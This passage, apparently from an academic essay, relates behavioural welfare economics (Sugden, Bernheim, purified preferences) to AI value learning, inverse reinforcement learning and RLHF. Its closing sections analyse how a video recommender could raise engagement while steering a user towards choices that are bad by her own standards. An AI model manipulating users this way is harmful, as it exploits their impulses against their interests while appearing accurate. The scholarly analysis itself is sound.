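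Bernheim replies that economists could present much of behavioural welfare economics as advice to citizens too. Sugden partly agrees, but adds that citizens must then accept that they make the errors a policy is meant to correct. Most people would admit, for example, that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably support a regulator who makes insurers display the most important clauses prominently.

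Fuel-economy rules for new cars are harder to justify in this way. Sunstein supports them because he thinks buyers give too little weight to running costs, even when a label shows them. Sugden asks whether the buyers agree. If they don't, a contractarian can't defend the rules as correcting their mistakes. As Sugden tells it, Sunstein's answer is that some errors are so obvious and important that we needn't wait for a definition of error. This is convincing when a bill or receipt can prove the error, as with the customer who switched to a more expensive electricity tariff. But a buyer who has read the label may care more about the car's other features.

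Sugden's choice of audience raises a problem. The inhabitants of a small town might vote to protect its traditional shops and then shop at a new hypermarket. Sugden acknowledges that people's preferences as voters and as shoppers can differ in this way, and says he is addressing them as shoppers. He doesn't claim that the shopper's preferences have more authority, and he leaves voters free to reject his advice. But he has still chosen to advise people in only one of the two contexts in which they judge the hypermarket.

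### Someone who wants fewer options

An Amsterdam worker has ordered an apple for next week. She knows she will want a Mars bar when the apple arrives, so she asks the caterer to refuse if she tries to change her order. Should the caterer agree?

P* does not rank her options as long as the planner counts both her order in advance and her choice on the day. An economist who treats her impatience as an error would bind her to the apple, but he would first have to show that it is an error.

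The result under the opportunity criterion depends on the day. Today, the chance to place a binding order is an extra option, which she can ignore. Next week, a binding order will leave her with only the apple, when she could have had either snack. She might offer the caterer 50 cents to exchange it, and he might be happy to accept. A rule that holds them both to the original order blocks an exchange they could carry out, so the interactive criterion fails unless we say that she gave up her right to exchange the apple when she placed the order.

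Sugden concedes that he says little in his book about people who recognise their own lack of self-control and want to restrict their future options, and that he was perhaps too quick to doubt that there are many of them. He would leave some cases out of his theory, such as a private resolution to go running every morning, because they involve nobody else. But he can't exclude the worker's order for that reason, because it is a transaction with the caterer.

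As with Joe at the counter, much depends on what she thinks when the snack arrives. Suppose she reaches for the Mars bar while still believing that the apple would be better for her. Thoma regards self-control failure as the exception in which people plausibly do act against a preference they have. P* still leaves the apple and the Mars bar unranked, because she fully understood both options when she reached for the Mars bar. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's approach does better here, because she has reached the same conclusion from both points of view.

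She may instead sincerely change her mind and think last week's order was priggish. The caterer would then be enforcing one of her opinions against another. He could defend this by saying that she asked him to, but not by claiming to know that the apple is better for her.

If an employer removed chocolate from the canteen to help one worker, he would also take it away from colleagues who had never asked for help. A binding order restricts only the person who places it. A contractarian could recommend that caterers offer binding orders without deciding which workers have a problem with self-control.

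## Machines that learn values from behaviour

A value learner is a computer system that infers what a person values from behaviour or stated judgments and acts on the inference. One example is a video service with millions of users, which relies mostly on their clicks, whereas a caterer who is unsure whether to honour last week's order can ask the customer. The service's designers face the same problem of conflicting choices as the planner, and what the system shows people also affects what they choose next.

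### From choices to a reward

Computer scientists often approach this problem through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to choose actions that earn a high total. The inverse method is used to estimate, from a person's behaviour, the reward function she seems to be pursuing.

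Behaviour alone can't identify a person's reward function. As *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out, any behaviour is rational for someone whose reward is always zero. The system also needs an assumption about how a person's choices follow from her reward and depart from it. The most common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that she makes random errors but makes worse ones less often. She chooses option c with a probability proportional to exp(αU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and α measures her reliability. She chooses at random when α is zero and nearly always chooses the best option when α is very high.

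Suppose Alice eats lunch at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. With two options, the formula sets the odds of her choosing doughnuts at exp(α × the difference in utility). Odds of two to one imply a utility difference of 0.69 if α is 1 and 0.35 if α is 2. The system can't determine which α is right, but doughnuts rank higher in both cases.

Developers of chatbots use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

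Assuming random error around a fixed reward is a simple form of preference purification. The designers attribute one unchanging ranking to the person, treat every departure from it as error, and remove the error. Suppose a system pooled answers from the student who values a mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, without recording her role. With equal numbers of answers from each role, it would estimate her value at about $5. With three answers as a seller for every one as a chooser, the estimate would rise to about $6. She gives neither figure in either role. The difference between her valuations is not random, because her answers are consistent within each role.

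Some recent work connects these methods to economics. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces learning from human feedback to revealed preference theory, and *Choice via AI* (2026) relates its model of a machine that chooses for people to Manzini and Mariotti's models of choice in stages. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites criticisms of revealed preference, while *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research on present bias and on how people construct their choices. The comparison with purification and P* goes further than the three most important papers on inferring preferences discussed below, which are by Evans et al., Armstrong et al. and Kleinberg et al. None of them cites Bernheim, Rangel or Sugden.

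### Modelling temptation

Someone may smoke every day but wish she could stop. A system that assumes people's mistakes are random will infer that she likes smoking, and may predict her behaviour well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue for modelling people's biases explicitly. Their system infers a person's utilities, false beliefs and impatience together.

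In their examples, people walk through a small grid of streets to lunch. They divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. In a simplified version, k is 1, and Alice values doughnuts at 6 and the café at 10. She starts four steps from the doughnut shop and six from the café. The doughnuts are then worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her and the café 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the doughnut shop and three from the café, the doughnuts are worth 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

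Given k and the value of doughnuts, the system can infer from this walk that the café is worth more than 8.4, or she wouldn't have set off for it, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the doughnuts. Under a model with only random error, her original route would have to be a slip.

Another walker, Beth, foresees that she would give in to temptation if she passed the doughnut shop, so she takes a longer route to the café. Evans and colleagues gave their system three walks by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. The system estimated a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the café, although she chose doughnuts more often. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café.

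This shows that the system interprets the walks roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence that either interpretation is correct, and 54 per cent is close to an even split. People's interpretations also depended on what they had seen before. In one experiment, subjects who first saw two walks that suggested a liking for the café rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's detour. In another, subjects without this background rated false beliefs or a simple liking for that doughnut shop above temptation.

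Evans and colleagues try to infer what they call "undiscounted preferences", so they count Alice's impatience as a bias and her plan as what she wants. This is purification with a more realistic account of error. It relies on the same judgement as the long-run criterion, and Alice's choices can't confirm that judgement. The system's inferences are easier to test when they concern false beliefs. If Beth seems to be heading for a noodle shop that is closed, someone can tell her and see whether she changes direction.

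A person may also choose badly because she is still learning how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models someone whose choices improve over time. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. It still assumes that her reward is fixed and that she is learning to pursue it. Savage's revision of his Allais choices showed how hard it can be to tell this kind of learning from forming a new preference.

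### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Adding more biases to the model won't solve the general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the output of a decision procedure p, called a planner, applied to a reward function R. The system receives only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

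For any behaviour and any reward function, some procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The following pairs of procedure and reward function all fit Alice's walk, and would fit equally well if the system knew what she would do in every possible street.

| What Alice values | How she chooses | Best lunch for her |
|---|---|---|
| Café 10, doughnuts 6 | Gives in to nearby temptation | Café |
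| Café −10, doughnuts −6 | Reverses the sign of every value, then gives in to nearby temptation | Neither, but doughnuts before the café |
| Nothing | Does the same whatever she values | It makes no difference |
| Exactly what she does | Takes what she values most | Doughnuts |
| Anything except what she does | Takes what she values least | Anything but doughnuts |

In the second row, the anti-rational one, Alice hates the café but heads straight for it because she acts against her own preferences. The fourth row makes her perfectly rational by rewarding whatever she does in each situation. This resembles describing the options in so much detail that no two choices can conflict.

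These differences matter when the system acts for Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about systems that don't know the reward. Whatever such a system does, it will fall short of the best outcome under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Since every reward function fits Alice's behaviour, watching her can't rule out that reward function.

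Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits also determines the behaviour, because a short instruction applies the procedure to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the last three rows. Those rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
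3. Reversing a pair takes little more than two minus signs, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that expressed the sensible explanation of Alice in a single symbol, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the last three rows. Their reasons are that it must specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. The third step doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its reverse would be nearly as simple.

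Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people rule out the reversed explanation using shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They also conclude that designers must build such assumptions into a system, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone. These assumptions are enough to reject the explanation that Alice hates the café. They help less in deciding whether she is weak-willed near doughnuts or too strict with herself beforehand, since sensible people disagree about that.

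In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more informative assumption, that people make rational use of limited time and mental effort. A system would then expect more errors when a decision takes a lot of thought, and give more weight to choices people make after thinking longer. This could explain why shoppers forget sales tax, and it rules out the possibility that Alice works hard to get what she hates. But giving more weight to slow decisions is also a judgement about which choices should count. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the approach is extremely hard to carry out, and they reject its assumption that human goals roughly match evolution's.

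### A platform that sees only how long people watch

Even a well-meaning designer can do harm by misinterpreting behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform whose designer wants to benefit users but can observe only how much they watch. Each user has an impulsive System 1 and a forward-looking System 2. When a video appeals to System 1, the user watches the next one automatically. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to leave.

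Suppose each video is worth 3 to her while she is still interested, and costs 1 in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each video, there is a probability q that System 2 is still interested, and a separate probability p that System 1 keeps her watching regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the videos. On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) videos and then watches another p/(1 − p) that do nothing for her. Her net benefit from a visit is

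(3 − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

If q is 0.5, making the videos more moreish has the following effects.

| Moreishness (p) | Average videos per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 4 |
| **0.5** | 3 | 3 |
| **0.75** | 5 | 1 |
| **0.8** | 6 | 0 |
| **Above 0.8** | 0 | 0 |

Viewing peaks where the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point, System 2 foresees that a visit would do her more harm than good, and she stops coming. Until then, the platform sees only rising viewing. It would also see average visits lengthen from two videos to three if it left p at zero and raised q to two-thirds by making videos that hold her interest for longer. Her benefit would then rise to 6 instead of falling to 3.

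Videos that are more moreish can also be more valuable, in which case some moreishness may leave the user better off. The platform therefore needs other evidence. It could ask people how many videos they had wanted to watch. If they wanted to watch two and watched three, p is about 0.5. It could also insert a break and see whether people leave, or check whether they visit less often as their visits get longer.

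Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat System 2's as her "actual" ones. Infante and colleagues denied that System 2 could play this role. The assumption is reasonable for someone who deletes her account, returns, and asks a friend to change her password, because she recognises the conflict herself. The platform has no such evidence about someone who just watches a lot of videos and says nothing about it.

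### Judging answers instead of recovering a reward

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there is usually a complete reward function to find. They argue that people construct preferences from values such as health and friendship, that some of these values can't be weighed against each other, and that preferences change with context and over time. This is close to Thoma's view that a person's concerns may be too vague to determine a ranking.

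Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reinterpret how chatbot developers use people's comparisons of answers. The people comparing them usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which would make their own lives go better. On this view, the resulting scores approximate a standard for answers rather than anyone's "true reward function". They argue that designers should aim openly at such standards, chosen by agreement among the people affected. A good assistant, for example, would recognise that some options are hard to compare, and help the user choose without pretending to know which is better.

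This removes the need for an inner rational agent when the task is to write a helpful answer. People still disagree about the standard, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats whose preferences to follow as the central question for welfare. The assistant also still has to find out what each user wants, which is difficult when a user wants different things at different times.

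### A long video at night

At eleven at night, Nina picks a two-hour video over a twenty-minute one. In the morning, she blocks long videos for the coming night, and at eleven she lifts the block. A program that arranges her screen has recorded this pattern for weeks. What should it show her tonight?

The machine should first check that a user's choices concern the same thing. If she blocks long videos only to avoid watching them before work, her choices don't conflict. But suppose both choices are about what she watches at eleven, and differ only in when she makes them.

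P* then ranks neither video above the other. It still ranks a video without adverts above the same video with them, if she never chooses the version with adverts when both are available. Where P* gives no ranking, the assistant has to decide on other grounds, perhaps by keeping her most recent settings. If the app had hidden how long the videos were, the designers could show her. If she then chose the short one, they would have good reason to discard her earlier choices.

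An assistant that purifies Nina's preferences has to decide which of her choices is the mistake. Suppose the long video gives her 10 units of enjoyment and 12 units of tiredness the next day, and she always counts later effects at three-quarters of their value. At night, the video is worth 10 − 9 = 1 to her, so she watches it. In the morning, both effects are in the future, so the video is worth 7.5 − 9 = −1.5, and she blocks it. If her impatience is an error, the video makes her worse off by 12 − 10 = 2, and the assistant should keep the block.

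Alternatively, she may not be impatient. The video may give her 13 units of enjoyment, which she underestimates as 10 in the morning because she isn't yet tired or in need of distraction. Its net value is 13 − 12 = 1 at night, but in the morning she expects 10 − 12 = −2. She behaves as before, but now the video makes her better off by 1 and the block is the mistake.

An assistant's designers could use regularisation to fit a single score to all her choices without claiming that it measures what she really wants. If she chose the long video on twenty nights and blocked it on ten mornings, the Boltzmann formula with α set to 1 scores the long video 0.69 above the short one. If the designers count each morning three times, the short video scores higher. Either score might be good enough for ordering a list that she can scroll through. Neither would justify refusing to lift her block, because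 the result depends on a weighting that the designers chose.

Asking Nina could reveal a factual mistake, such as expecting the video to be shorter. As with Joe and the cake, it could also reveal that she was acting against her own view at eleven, or that she had sincerely changed her mind. If she has changed her mind, her answer is one more judgement that depends on the context. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as minor as question order.

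Even then, the assistant could ask Nina to agree to a rule. For example, she might agree, both in the morning and at night, to wait ten minutes before lifting the block. The assistant could enforce the rule because she had agreed to it, without deciding whether she is right about the video in the morning or at night.

### When the system shapes the choices

Designers can reply that a model can be useful without describing a hidden self. A program that suggests groceries or plans a journey can score options by weighing price against quality, or time against comfort, even if nobody believes those exact weights exist in the user's mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such scores for narrow tasks where people are willing to make these trade-offs. An economist's model of unemployment can similarly assign one home to every job seeker, because the model doesn't affect where anyone lives.

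Nina's assistant, however, influences the choices it learns from. Suppose it responds to the higher score by putting the long video at the top of her screen and starting it automatically. The next month, she watches it on 28 nights instead of 20 and still blocks it on ten mornings. The score rises from 0.69 to 1.03, and the designers can predict her evenings more accurately. But the assistant caused some of the viewing they are predicting, so their accuracy is poor evidence that it is helping her. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform could correctly predict the average length of every user's visit while steering them all towards a benefit of zero.

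Keeping separate scores for morning and night would avoid averaging them, but if evenings score higher than mornings, a system that maximises the total could raise it by keeping her up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems that rank outcomes within each context but not across contexts. Such a system's rankings would not favour her spending time in one context over the other. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

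P* also depends on the assistant's behaviour. If every video starts automatically, the record contains only choices Nina made with automatic play on. Turning it off on randomly chosen nights would show whether it affects her choice. The opportunity criterion alone is little help, because automatic play leaves every video available.

Nina's choices are harder to interpret if she stops blocking long videos after a few months. Her choices then agree with each other, so P* ranks the long video higher, an economist looking for her latent preference sees no conflict to correct, and a single score fits well. She may have discovered that late films suit her, or the assistant may have worn her down. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where she chooses badly by her own reward function. To apply that test, the designers would need to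 know Nina's reward function, which, by Armstrong and Mindermann's own argument, they can't learn from her behaviour alone.
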